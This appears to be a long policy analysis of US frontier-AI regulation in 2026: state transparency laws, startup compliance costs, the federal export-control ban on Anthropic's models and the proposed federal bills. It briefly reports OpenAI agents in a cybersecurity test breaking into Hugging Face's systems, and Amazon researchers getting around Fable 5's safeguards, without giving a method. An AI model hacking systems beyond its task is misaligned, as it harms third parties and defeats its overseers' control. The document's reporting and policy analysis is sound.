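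AI may also reduce the cost of the paperwork. *Automated Compliance* (2026), from the Institute for Law & AI, suggests that lawmakers could write rules that take effect only once AI can do most of the compliance work, which would ease the worry that rules favour large firms. Automation would help most with drafting and filing reports, and less with audits, which require someone independent to check the company's account. The proposal could also leave a dangerous model unregulated until AI could do that work.

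### After a year of SB 53

California has not yet published official results. The emergency office must send the legislature its first anonymised summary of incidents on January 1, 2027, and the law does not require anyone to report what compliance cost.

Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* estimates that the law affects about five to eight companies, including OpenAI. Brookings also wrote that no existing model met the compute threshold, but after the Illinois law passed, Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* reported that a handful did. The affected companies have revenue above $500 million, so they are not Little Tech, even if some were startups a few years ago.

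Two think tanks that reviewed the laws in autumn 2026 judged the approach favourably. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandatory transparency the right starting point because the technology changes too fast for detailed rules, although AEI also published Rinehart's warnings about cost. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, calls SB 53 "a critical first step" towards better evidence about AI risks. One of the report's writers has since joined Anthropic and one of its advisers has joined OpenAI, both of which are covered by SB 53.

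Singer and colleagues also describe choices that California still has to make, such as which companies the law should cover and how detailed their safety plans should be. A vague two-page plan costs much less than a detailed one, so the cost of compliance depends partly on what the state accepts.

SB 53 also costs companies little because it requires little of them. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the platform for sharing models. According to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026), SB 53 did not cover the attack, which Senator Wiener calls a mistake. The law's definitions partly explain the gap. A developer that loses control of a model has to report it only if someone is hurt or killed, and other harm counts only if it is catastrophic. Lawmakers had narrowed some of these definitions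 to satisfy opponents.

Narrowing the reporting requirement saved companies very little. A developer whose model has broken into another company will investigate anyway, and writing a summary for the state might take a few more days of staff time. The cost of compliance is therefore a weak argument for leaving such incidents out, though a company might fear that its report would lead to lawsuits or bad publicity.

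The investors agree that the evidence on cost is poor. In April, Ramaswamy and Perault (2026) wrote in *The Evidence Gap* that courts rarely have systematic data on the costs or benefits of state AI laws. They want states to estimate both before passing a law and to review the results every six to twelve months. They also suggest that companies could report their costs anonymously to the Commerce Department. These are good proposals, and they would have improved the debate over SB 53. But seven months earlier, the same two writers had claimed that the costs of state laws far outweigh their benefits, which nobody can know if the data on both are missing.

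### Fast-growing startups and the revenue test

a16z prefers a revenue test to one based on computing or training costs, because revenue shows that a company has customers and can probably afford a lawyer. California and New York now use the measure it recommended, but the firm still has an objection. One company reached a revenue rate of $500 million a year after about 15 months with few employees, and Perault and his colleague Guido Appenzeller complain that California's law would put such a company in the same category as Google.

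The objection overlooks how the law measures revenue. A revenue rate takes the latest month's sales and multiplies them by twelve, whereas the law counts what the company actually earned in the previous calendar year. Suppose a company starts in January and its revenue rate rises steadily to $500 million after 15 months:

| | Revenue rate at start of year | Revenue rate at end of year | Revenue earned |
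|---|---|---|---|
| First year | $0 | $400 million | $200 million |
| Second year | $400 million | $800 million | $600 million |

The company's yearly sales first exceed $500 million in its second year, so the heavier duties begin in January of its third. By then its annualized sales have been above $500 million for nine months and have reached $800 million. A company growing that fast has had time and money to hire a compliance team. It might reasonably ask for a few months' grace after crossing the threshold, as Illinois allows for audits.

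It would also have to train a frontier model. A company that sells a product built on someone else's model is not covered, however much it earns. Appenzeller says that the average startup in a16z's portfolio with its own model starts from an open-source one and trains it further, and he asks whose computing would count. SB 53 is fairly clear on this, since it defines a frontier developer by the computing power that the person "has used, or intends to use". If a startup spends $50,000 adapting a published model to legal documents, the original developer's FLOPs do not count toward the startup's total.

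Appenzeller's most sympathetic example is a startup of seven people, most with doctorates in computer science and none with legal training. He says some small teams raise more than $100 million. At $2 per chip-hour, $100 million buys about 7 × 10^25 FLOPs, so a team that spent all of it on one model would still fall short of the threshold. A team with more money could cross it. If that team had little revenue, it would need California's short report, which one member could write in a day, and a procedure for incidents and whistleblowers. It would not need an impact assessment or an outside audit, the two requirements that Appenzeller says would slow such a team down.

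More small companies will enter this lighter category as computing gets cheaper, because the state laws, unlike SB 1047, set no minimum training cost. Crowell & Moring cites projections of about 30 models above 10^26 FLOPs by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Appenzeller's "time bomb" fairly describes the compute threshold, but its effect under these laws would be mild as long as the revenue test remains. California's technology department must advise the legislature every year on whether to update the definitions.

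The California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) adds together the revenue of companies under common control. A startup that a large company controls would therefore count as large itself. Venture investors usually own minority stakes, so most startups they fund would not have to count one another's revenue.

The revenue test may also exempt some companies that it should cover. A laboratory that had raised $3 billion, trained one of the world's most capable models and sold nothing would not have to publish a safety plan. Its model would be as dangerous as one from a company with customers, and it could easily afford the work. A test that counted either revenue or money raised would cover this laboratory, but also the young, well-funded companies that a16z wants to protect.

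### Whether three laws cost three times as much

Perault makes the investors' case against differing state laws in *Setting the Agenda for Global AI Leadership* (2025). He argues that each new state adds work that a large platform's lawyers can handle but a startup's engineers cannot. He concludes that a patchwork of laws could "cripple Little Tech", but gives no figures.

How much each additional law costs depends on how much of it is new:

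total cost = cost of the first law × [1 + (number of states − 1) × share of each further law that needs new work]

| States with a law | 10% of each further law is new | Each law is entirely different |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.2 times the cost of one law | 3 times |
| 50 | 5.9 times | 50 times |

The three frontier laws are much closer to the middle column. DLA Piper (2026) calls them very similar in scope and substance, apart from the audits in Illinois. A developer can write one safety plan for all three, and if it reports every incident within 72 hours, it also meets California's 15-day deadline. Bills in Michigan and Massachusetts share this core, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. SB 53 also prevents California's cities and counties from adding frontier rules.

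The state laws may still diverge. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes the Illinois act as part of an emerging patchwork. From 2028, the act's audits will make up a large share of new work. New York has given its new office in the Department of Financial Services the power to write further rules (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). If that office asked for a safety plan in a different format, or Massachusetts refused to accept an Illinois audit, developers would have to repeat work without making anyone safer.

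Developers can keep costs down by following the strictest state's rule everywhere, but that lets one state set policy for the whole country. Crowell & Moring notes that the laws apply to any developer whose models people in those states can use, which includes practically every major developer. Perault and Ramaswamy's complaint about who should set national policy is legitimate, and it would remain so even if compliance were free.

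The evidence that differing laws multiply costs is much stronger for companies that use AI to make decisions about people. Fortune's article gives the example of a hiring tool, which must meet California's rules on bias testing and four years of record-keeping, Colorado's rules on impact assessments, and New York City's rules on independent bias audits. Each place defines the basic terms differently. A ten-person startup could easily sell such a tool and might need separate legal advice for each market.

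Those laws regulate the use of AI. Perault wants a national law on building models, which would save a few large developers some duplicate work but wouldn't change the hiring startup's costs unless Congress also overrode the laws on use.

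## The 2026 federal review of new models

All three state laws let developers decide when to release their models. In June 2026, the federal government took that decision away from Anthropic and then from OpenAI, although Congress had passed no law on frontier models and President Trump had just signed an order disclaiming any licensing. Investors had long predicted that government control over releases would cause delay and favour companies with access to officials. That summer's events are a first, rough test of both predictions.

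### The draft order of May

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented hacking abilities, and offered it only to a small group of American technology companies and financial institutions through Project Glasswing. The White House soon began to influence who else could have it. Kahn (2026) reports in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* that officials stopped Anthropic from adding more companies. They did not apply the same scrutiny when OpenAI widened access to GPT-5.5, which was almost as capable.

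Officials were also drafting an executive order. Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, suggested a licensing system like the FDA's for drugs, and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, publicly rebuked him. The draft was milder, inviting companies to submit their most advanced models to national security agencies up to 90 days before release. The Next Web's *The rules for reviewing frontier AI models are secret* describes this review as mandatory, but Kahn calls it voluntary, and *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Arnold & Porter, describes it as a request.

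Trump postponed the signing on May 21, when some of the executives he had invited were already travelling to Washington. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who had been his AI adviser until March, phoned him that day to object, and Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg made similar calls. According to a Politico story that Kahn cites, Sacks feared that voluntary vetting would act as de facto licensing and slow releases, and that a later administration could easily make it compulsory.

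Anthropic and OpenAI, two leading developers, had supported the draft, while Musk and Zuckerberg, whose companies were trying to catch up, opposed it. Anyone who suspects regulatory capture could cite this split as evidence, but neither man runs a startup. Both could reach the president by phone, and they used that access to oppose regulation, whereas investors expect incumbents to use such access to support it.

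### Executive Order 14409

Trump signed a revised order on June 2 that cut the review from 90 days to 30 but kept the classified testing. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave agencies 60 days to design tests of hacking ability and decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would decide which models qualified. Under a voluntary framework, a developer could ask whether its model was covered, give the government access for up to 30 days, and help officials choose "trusted partners" to receive the model early.

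The order has no compute threshold, so it could cover a startup that cheaply trained a model with exceptional hacking skills. Because the tests are classified, the startup would have to ask the government whether its model is covered.

The wait could also last longer than 30 days. That period comes before the developer gives the model to trusted partners, and the order doesn't limit how long the partners may have it before the developer sells it to the public.

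Section 3(c) gave opponents of licensing the assurance they wanted, a disclaimer that nothing in the section authorises "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting" for new models. But the disclaimer does not limit the powers the government has outside that section, and the order gives no one a right to enforce it in court. Arnold & Porter pointed out that the order does not mention any consequences for a developer that declines to take part, which left agencies room to create some.

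NYU Stern's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026) argues that the order rejected an "FDA for AI" while laying the foundation for one, because a mandatory system would need the same kind of test to determine when a model becomes dangerous. Officials later acted without waiting for that test.

### Anthropic's models go offline

Anthropic released two versions of a new model on June 9. Fable 5, the public version, had strong safeguards against hacking requests. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a few Glasswing partners.

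Three days later, Anthropic received an export control directive. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the directive barred all foreign nationals, including the company's own foreign employees, from using either model inside or outside the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. Its older models stayed available.

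The government acted on a report from Amazon, whose researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to identify software flaws. Amazon's chief executive took the concern to the Treasury secretary, according to The Next Web's *Silicon Valley backed Trump to kill AI regulation* (2026). A founder with two employees could hardly have done that, which supports the investors' warning about access to officials.

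Anthropic considered the finding minor. In one case, Fable 5 had written code showing how to exploit a flaw. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every other model Anthropic tested could do the same, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this conclusion, and the directive gave no details of the government's concern. If Anthropic is right, the ban fails the marginal-risk test proposed by a16z's Martin Casado, because the technique gave attackers nothing they could not get elsewhere.

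Anthropic had voluntarily worked with the government to test Fable 5's safeguards before release, but it still lost the model three days after launch. A startup that paid for such testing would have been no more certain of keeping its model than one that skipped it.

On June 26, the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 approved organisations. It lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* reports that the Commerce Department dropped its licence requirement after Anthropic made security commitments. Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases. It also promised the government earlier access to important new models, dedicated staff and a large amount of computing power for official testing and research. Few startups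 could offer that much in return for permission to sell a model.

### OpenAI's limited release

OpenAI had planned to release its GPT-5.6 models to everyone on June 26. At the government's request, it instead gave them to a small group of partners. Roytburg and Nolan (2026) reported that the government had to clear each customer. The Next Web (2026) reported that there were about 20 partners and that no American company had launched a frontier model under a government-managed access list before.

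The restriction covered the whole series. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) describes Sol as the flagship, but the preview also included Luna, the cheapest model, and Terra, which performed about as well as the existing GPT-5.5. If the concern was Sol's hacking ability, it is hard to see why customers had to wait for the other two. OpenAI agreed to the limits because it saw them as the best route to a wider release, but wrote that this kind of process should not become the long-term default because it keeps the best tools from users, developers and defenders.

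The government cleared a broad launch on July 8, and OpenAI released the models the next day.

### The cost of the delays

Press accounts of the Anthropic ban's length range from two weeks, in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026), to The Next Web's "roughly three-week freeze". By Anthropic's dates, the public lost access to Fable 5 for 19 days. The table applies each delay to the startup from the 2023 example, which has $300 million in the bank and spends $20 million a month.

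| Model | Dates | Days | Spending by the example startup | Share of its capital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | June 12 to July 1 | 19 | $12.7 million | 4.2% |
| Mythos 5, for the first approved organisations | June 12 to June 26 | 14 | $9.3 million | 3.1% |
| GPT-5.6 | June 26 to July 9 | 13 | $8.7 million | 2.9% |

These delays would have hurt such a startup but not ruined it, and they were shorter than the 30 days in the order or the 90 days in the May draft. But in mid-June nobody at Anthropic knew that the ban would end after 19 days, and a startup trying to raise money then might have found no investor willing to commit without knowing when it would end.

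The loss looks larger when set against a model's short life. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that Anthropic made an upgraded version, Fable 5.1, generally available on September 1. That was 84 days after Fable 5 came out:

share of its time as the newest version = 19 ÷ 84 ≈ 23%

The ban lasted for almost a quarter of the time that Fable 5 was the newest version. Anthropic could keep selling its older models during the ban, but a company with only one product would have had nothing to sell.

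Safety testing probably cost much less than waiting would have. OpenAI spent more than 700,000 chip-hours on automated attempts to get around GPT-5.6's safeguards. At $2 an hour, that is $1.4 million, or about two days of spending for the example startup. The figure excludes staff and outside testers, but it is consistent with experience under the state laws, where the direct cost of compliance looks small for anyone able to train a frontier model.

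### Startups that use other companies' models

None of the developers that the government held back in June was a startup, but startups were affected as customers. Engine argued on their behalf that founders with little time and money need to know that the AI tools they build on will remain available as they grow. It accepted that the security concerns had merit but objected to "scattershot, inconsistent responses" and asked for a predictable, accountable process with measures proportionate to the risk.

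Engine did not estimate how many startups lost business. The number may have been small, because Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days and few companies could have built a product that depended on it. Most could return to an older Anthropic model or switch to a competitor's. A similar ban on a model that had been on sale for a year would do far more damage.

Some effects outlasted the ban, including Anthropic's new filter, which also blocked harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging and passed them to the older Opus 4.8. A startup selling a coding tool would have noticed this, although users had already complained that Fable 5's safeguards were too broad.

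Lists of approved customers can also distort competition among companies that build on the models, a problem that the investors' arguments about licensing had mostly overlooked. For 13 days, about 20 organisations could build with GPT-5.6 while their competitors could not. The executive order describes trusted partners mainly as a way to protect critical infrastructure. It mentions rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities among the operators that should get help with access to cybersecurity tools, including covered models, but does not mention startups. If releasing models to approved customers first becomes normal, established customers could regularly get a head start over new ones, even if every developer is treated equally.

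### The framework that few companies saw

Agencies had until August 1 to turn the June order into a working framework, and the White House announced that they had met the deadline. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that officials would not disclose what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it.

Three days later, officials went through the framework with AI companies at the White House. Accounts differ on how many small companies took part. *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) lists Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and "a variety of smaller companies" that it does not name. Semafor, as cited by The Next Web, reported that officials had generally left smaller and open-source developers out of these conversations. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook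 private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) cites a source who said that only a handful of companies were in the room when officials discussed the framework. Forlini and Nolan's source may both be right if some small companies came to the White House that day but missed that discussion.

The public details of the review come from leaks. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) reported in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* that open models are exempt. For closed models, Nolan reports that officials had not clearly defined what counts as "state-of-the-art" or as a national security risk. Officials from across the administration, rather than a single agency, would review the models.

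Officials also told companies to submit models as close to launch as possible rather than early versions. This lengthens the delay, because the review then mostly follows the developer's own testing instead of overlapping with it. During the review, the government would keep the model in a secure environment, and the developer's staff would have limited access to it. That closes a gap in the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, which would let a large company use an unreleased model internally while it waited. But the limited access could also stop a startup's engineers from improving their only product for up to a month.

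Small and open-source developers told Nolan that the framework might entrench closed models by giving them a government seal of approval. In September, more than 25 organisations, led by Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for Democracy and Technology, wrote to the White House asking it to publish the framework. The Next Web notes that the signers ranged from the conservative Americans for Prosperity to the consumer group Public Citizen. They warned that keeping the framework secret could entrench the most powerful labs while open-source developers worked without knowing its terms. The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued under the Freedom of Information Act for the text and the legal authority behind it.

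The complaint is stronger than the usual claim that regulation favours incumbents, because it does not depend on the cost of compliance. Even a free, quick review would favour companies that knew what the reviewers wanted. The same thing happened with medical devices, where clear public criteria shortened the wait for approval.

There is a case for some secrecy, since published tests could show attackers and hostile governments what the reviewers check and what they miss. But the White House could keep the test questions secret and still publish who must take part, who decides, how long the review lasts and how to appeal, none of which would help a hacker much. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the framework was still unpublished on September 10, and it was still secret in mid-October.

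### Was it licensing?

The June ban on Anthropic's models was clearly a form of licensing, because the company needed the Commerce Department's permission to offer them to foreigners, but it was not a general licensing system. OpenAI's case is harder to classify because the company received only a request.

Adam Conner's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the liberal Center for American Progress, makes the fullest argument that the request was not really voluntary. Two weeks earlier, OpenAI had seen the government take a competitor's models off the market. It then let the government limit its first customers and waited for official clearance before a wider launch. Conner argues that no single step amounts to licensing but that together they do. Fortune (2026) agreed, calling the result "essentially a licensing regime" that officials denied running.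 One AI executive told Politico that it was a European-style licensing regime, although the EU's AI Act does not require a permit to release a general-purpose model.

OpenAI never tested what would happen if it refused, but it stood to lose its most important product for weeks and so had little reason to try. The label therefore fits the events of June and early July.

It fits what came later less clearly. Google gave the government early access to its 3.5 Flash Cyber model in July, and Anthropic released Fable 5.1 in September. In June, Saif Khan, a Commerce Department adviser under President Biden, had called the government's actions "an almost complete moratorium on new releases". That proved wrong, since both blocked models were on sale within two weeks. As long as the framework stays secret, outsiders cannot tell whether companies now submit their models willingly or whether officials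 have asked anyone to wait.

### The September accord

The White House's second voluntary arrangement was public. On September 29, Trump signed an accord with the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns xAI. It is titled the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). The companies promised strong internal controls, an independent outside auditor and a board committee to read the auditors' reports. Trump called the accord "morally binding" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*).

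On December 3, the White House published the first deadlines. By December 31, each company must form a team to monitor model safety, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). Minimum internal standards are due by January 31, 2027. The companies will also aim to hold a board committee's first compliance review by that date, but the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

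The accord places no duties on startups and doesn't delay any model. It could hurt startups later, because it says "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations". If Congress then required audits of other companies, six very large companies would already have worked out what a proper audit looks like. Microsoft's 2023 offer to help set licence conditions raised the same problem.

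They still have some access to the discussion. Scott Kupor, a former managing partner of a16z, is a vice chair of the government task force that agreed the deadlines with the companies. a16z has also invested in OpenAI and xAI, two of the developers that signed.

### What the investors said

Techdirt's *Trump's AI Oversight Plan Is Everything VCs Claimed To Hate*, published before Trump signed the June order, accused a16z's founders of opposing government testing only when a Democrat proposed it. Andreessen had called President Biden's approach to AI a path to tyranny, and had recently said on podcasts that he was glad Biden's policies were gone. Under Biden's approach, OpenAI and Anthropic had voluntarily let a standards agency test their models, and the agency could not stop a release.

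Masnick returned to the subject on June 29, after the government had restricted both companies. He quoted a 2024 podcast in which Andreessen and Horowitz complained that Biden would not meet them and described a three-hour dinner with Trump. Masnick concluded that they had wanted access, not better policy. The quotations show that access mattered a great deal to them, but they don't rule out an interest in policy, since the two men also discussed Trump's promise to repeal Biden's AI order.

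*A16z's Marc Andreessen Defends Targeted AI Regulation* (fabiopempy, 2026), a news item reposted on a blog, summarises a June 2026 article in which Andreessen attacked complex procedures and precautionary rules that delay new technology and entrench incumbents. He contrasted these with basic safety standards, honest measurement and protection against fraud, which he thought could help people trust and adopt a technology. The item presents his views alongside the ban on Anthropic's models but reports no comment from him on it. The ban was precautionary and delayed a product, so by his own criteria he ought to have opposed it.

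Horowitz had set a different standard on the 2024 podcast when he said the government should regulate "when things start happening that do need regulation". An official could claim that Mythos met this standard, because it could find and exploit serious flaws. The government did not include in its directive the evidence needed to judge whether Amazon's finding about Fable 5 also met it.

Techdirt was right that a16z's founders had treated a milder policy much more harshly. Neither The Next Web's long account of the industry's anger in June nor Nolan's report on the framework quotes anyone from the firm. But in July, the firm signed the open letter against restrictions on open models.

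Sacks changed his tone more clearly. In May he had warned of de facto licensing, but after the export controls he wrote that the administration hoped Anthropic would fix "the safety issue" so that Fable 5 could return to general release (quoted in InfoQ, 2026). He treated the ban as a temporary problem for Anthropic to solve, and said the administration wanted it solved as soon as possible.

Investors may have had practical reasons for caution. Industry representatives told Politico that they were afraid to press the White House for clearer rules in case it retaliated with export controls, and a firm with a stake in OpenAI had a similar reason to be careful. Some investors may even have benefited from the restrictions. *The Trump administration's ban on Anthropic's AI models is a licensing regime* accepts that the ban was probably good news for backers of startups with narrow, specialised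 models, which are much less likely to need an export licence. Nothing shows that either of these possible motives explains what a16z did.

### Two ways to read the episode

Many opponents of licensing believe the summer of 2026 proved them right. Officials decided in private which models could go on sale and which customers could have them first, and large companies learned the rules before small ones. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called the framework a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime" and expected it to be more arbitrary and burdensome than Biden's policy. Sacks's fear that voluntary vetting would not stay voluntary also seemed to be coming true within weeks.

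Conner, who wants more regulation, shares the worry about abuse. The Defense Department had been fighting Anthropic in court since February over whether the company was a supply-chain risk. Conner points out that a president with secret powers over model releases could delay a company he disliked and favour one in which his family had invested. Conner offers no evidence that this happened in June, but secret rules would make such abuse hard to detect.

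The government used export controls rather than a licensing law, which is a problem for this reading. It would have had those controls even if nobody had proposed licensing AI. Sacks and his allies won a delay and a shorter review, but the Commerce Department still blocked two models ten days after the order.

Others draw the opposite lesson, that officials were free to improvise because there was no proper law. Khan told Politico that the administration had long dismissed the risks and so had neither prepared nor hired experts, which made its decisions "opaque, almost vibes-based". Anthropic wants the government to have the power to block unsafe releases, through a legal process that is transparent, fair and based on technical facts. Paul Lekas of the Software and Information Industry Association, whose members include leading AI companies, also asked for a formal process. Under a law with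 published criteria and a right of appeal, Anthropic could have shown a judge that other models did the same thing as Fable 5.

Investors' responsibility for the lack of such a law is less certain. They fought licensing and SB 1047, but Congress had many other reasons not to act. The June order was also close to the voluntary federal testing in a16z's December 2025 roadmap. Later events suggest that voluntary testing gives companies little security when the same government can ban a model by other means.

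A statute would not necessarily have helped. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill sets no deadline for testing and would not have stopped the Commerce Department from using export controls as well. To prevent a repeat of what happened in June, Congress would have to set clear conditions for blocking a model and forbid officials to bypass them.

The episode is poor evidence about how a regular licensing system would work. Officials improvised the procedure in a few weeks, kept most of it secret and were worried almost entirely about hacking. A permanent agency might be slower because it would examine more risks, or faster because its staff would know what to look for. Fable 5 was offline for the 19 days it took to settle one dispute, which is no guide to how long a routine review would take under the bills members of Congress have since proposed.

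## The bills proposed in late 2026 and where they draw the line

By December 2026, Congress had two detailed proposals on frontier models: the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill, and a draft that Anthropic had circulated privately. Neither would require a licence or an official review before every release, but both would make the largest developers submit to outside checks. The commerce secretary could order an emergency halt under the FRONTIER Act, and a federal court could do so under Anthropic's draft. For startups, the main difference is that Anthropic's compute threshold is ten times lower.

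### The two House proposals

On June 4, two days after President Trump signed his executive order, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. According to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026), large frontier developers would have to write and carry out plans for dealing with risks before releasing new models. For three years, the 269-page draft would also override state laws on model development. DLA Piper's *US Federal* adds that the draft would require third-party audits.

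The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan (2026) said the draft would exempt startups and open-source developers from transparency reporting, contrasting it with a state law that requires developers of every size to summarise their training data. The stated exemption covers disclosure, so an open-weight developer at the frontier might still be subject to the other duties.

The sponsors then put their frontier rules into a separate bill, the House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), introduced on July 23. It sorts developers into three tiers, and those in each tier also have the duties of the tiers below it.

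| Tier | Who belongs to it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 FLOPs | A short public report on each new model; reports of serious incidents within 72 hours |
| Large | A frontier developer with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending in the past 36 months | A published safety plan, a yearly outside audit, registration and fees |
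| Very large | The same, with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending | Continuing assessment by a government-licensed outside verifier |

The startup from the earlier examples spends $20 million a month, or $720 million over 36 months. Even if it trained a model above 10^26 FLOPs, it would stay in the lowest tier, with duties much like those California already imposes on small developers.

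Under the bill, a large developer would have to register and pay the fee before training or releasing a frontier model. Officials would have no power to refuse a complete filing, so this is registration rather than a licence. A developer counts as large only if it meets both financial tests, so the bill, like the state laws, would not require a safety plan from a rich laboratory with no sales.

The bill does not exempt open-weight models. It lists releasing a model's weights among the changes that may require a new risk assessment, and therefore a new public report.

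### Emergency orders

The bill would let the commerce secretary suspend the training, release or internal use of any frontier model that posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", which it defines much as the state laws do. A provisional order could last 45 days. A final order would need written findings and could last 90 days, and the secretary could renew it on new findings.

These orders could apply to small developers as well as large ones. The example startup would spend $30 million, a tenth of its $300 million, while it waited out a provisional order. If a final order followed, the total would reach $90 million, or 30%. Both halts would be longer than the 19 days Fable 5 spent offline, and a company could challenge a provisional order in court only on constitutional grounds.

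The company would, however, know far more than Anthropic did in June. It could ask for a hearing, where the secretary would have to show it the evidence and prove the case, and a decision would be due within 30 days. The secretary would have to state in advance what would end the order. The bill also makes this procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. That would prevent much of the summer's improvisation, though an official could still try to use export controls for another stated reason, such as keeping a technology from a foreign country.

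An order suspending a model would extend to modified copies of it and, unless the order provided otherwise, to new models trained largely on its outputs. This could affect the many startups that adapt open-weight models. The order would bind the developer, its affiliates and successors, and anyone who knowingly acts together with them. A startup that had downloaded the weights months earlier and had no dealings with the developer would probably be free to keep using them, but a business partner might not be. Each day of violation could cost up to $10 million, so a partner would want to know quickly whether the order applied to it.

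### Anthropic's framework and its leaked draft

The Advanced AI Framework that Anthropic (2026) published in June would cover only developers that train models with more than 10^25 FLOPs and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*, it would cover Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and possibly Meta.

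In October, Politico obtained a draft bill based on the framework. The draft does not name Anthropic (Rijo, 2026, *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models*), but a company spokesperson confirmed the link, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). The draft defines a frontier developer as anyone who trains a model with more than 10^25 FLOPs, regardless of revenue, and uses a $500 million revenue threshold to separate the largest laboratories from the rest.

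| | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's framework | Anthropic's draft bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | 10^26 FLOPs | 10^25 FLOPs | 10^25 FLOPs |
| Does compute alone bring a developer under the rules? | Yes | No | Yes |
| Outside checks on the biggest developers | Yearly audit, plus a licensed verifier for the very largest | Regular independent evaluation | Evaluation every 180 days |
| Who could stop a model? | The commerce secretary | An agency or a court, as Congress chooses | A federal court |

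One of the powers the framework offers lawmakers comes close to a ban on deployment. An agency could forbid a company to release further models until it had completed missing reports or evaluations. This power would not apply to startups below the financial thresholds.

The draft gives developers more protection against a halt than the FRONTIER Act does. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a court in Washington to suspend a model, initially for 45 days. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, reports that the court would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the outside evaluators, and would have to weigh the harm to the developer and its users. Hashim also objects that evaluators could certify themselves, and one lawyer predicted that this would lead them to compete on price and leniency. Startups could afford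 cheap audits, but passing one would give customers little reason to trust them more.

Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, defended the court's role as a guard against abuse and promised changes, mainly to the clause overriding state laws. He also said the draft would not replace export controls (statement quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*). Under the draft, a startup could therefore win in court and still lose its model to a directive like the one in June. Mowshowitz would prefer officials to halt a dangerous model first and argue afterwards, because some AI disasters would be permanent.

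### Amodei's outline

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked for more in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). He proposed mandatory risk assessments and outside testing for frontier laboratories, evaluators working inside them, and government power to block risky training. He also proposed that companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build their next one, but he opposes a general pause. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that his proposals were received coldly outside Anthropic.

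Blocking training is the strictest power in any of these plans, and it resembles the licence to train that Microsoft proposed in 2023. The waiting period is milder for a startup than it sounds, because it applies to using a model for research, and a company that could sell its model in the meantime would keep earning money. If the wait applied only to models well ahead of existing ones, a startup trying to catch up would rarely face it, while the leaders would face it with each big advance. The startup would lose that advantage if "much stronger" were defined broadly enough to include improvements over a company's own earlier models, because a young company's second model is often far better than its first.

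Lorica generally prefers existing law to new rules, but in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation* (2026) he considers short delays to complete safety testing a reasonable compromise. He is less convinced by related proposals to make companies offer a model to the public for three to nine months before using it for their own research, because public use may not reveal what the model would do with access to a laboratory's tools.

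### David Sacks's objections

David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, is the best-known critic of these plans among investors. He still chairs the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, so he also has influence with the president.

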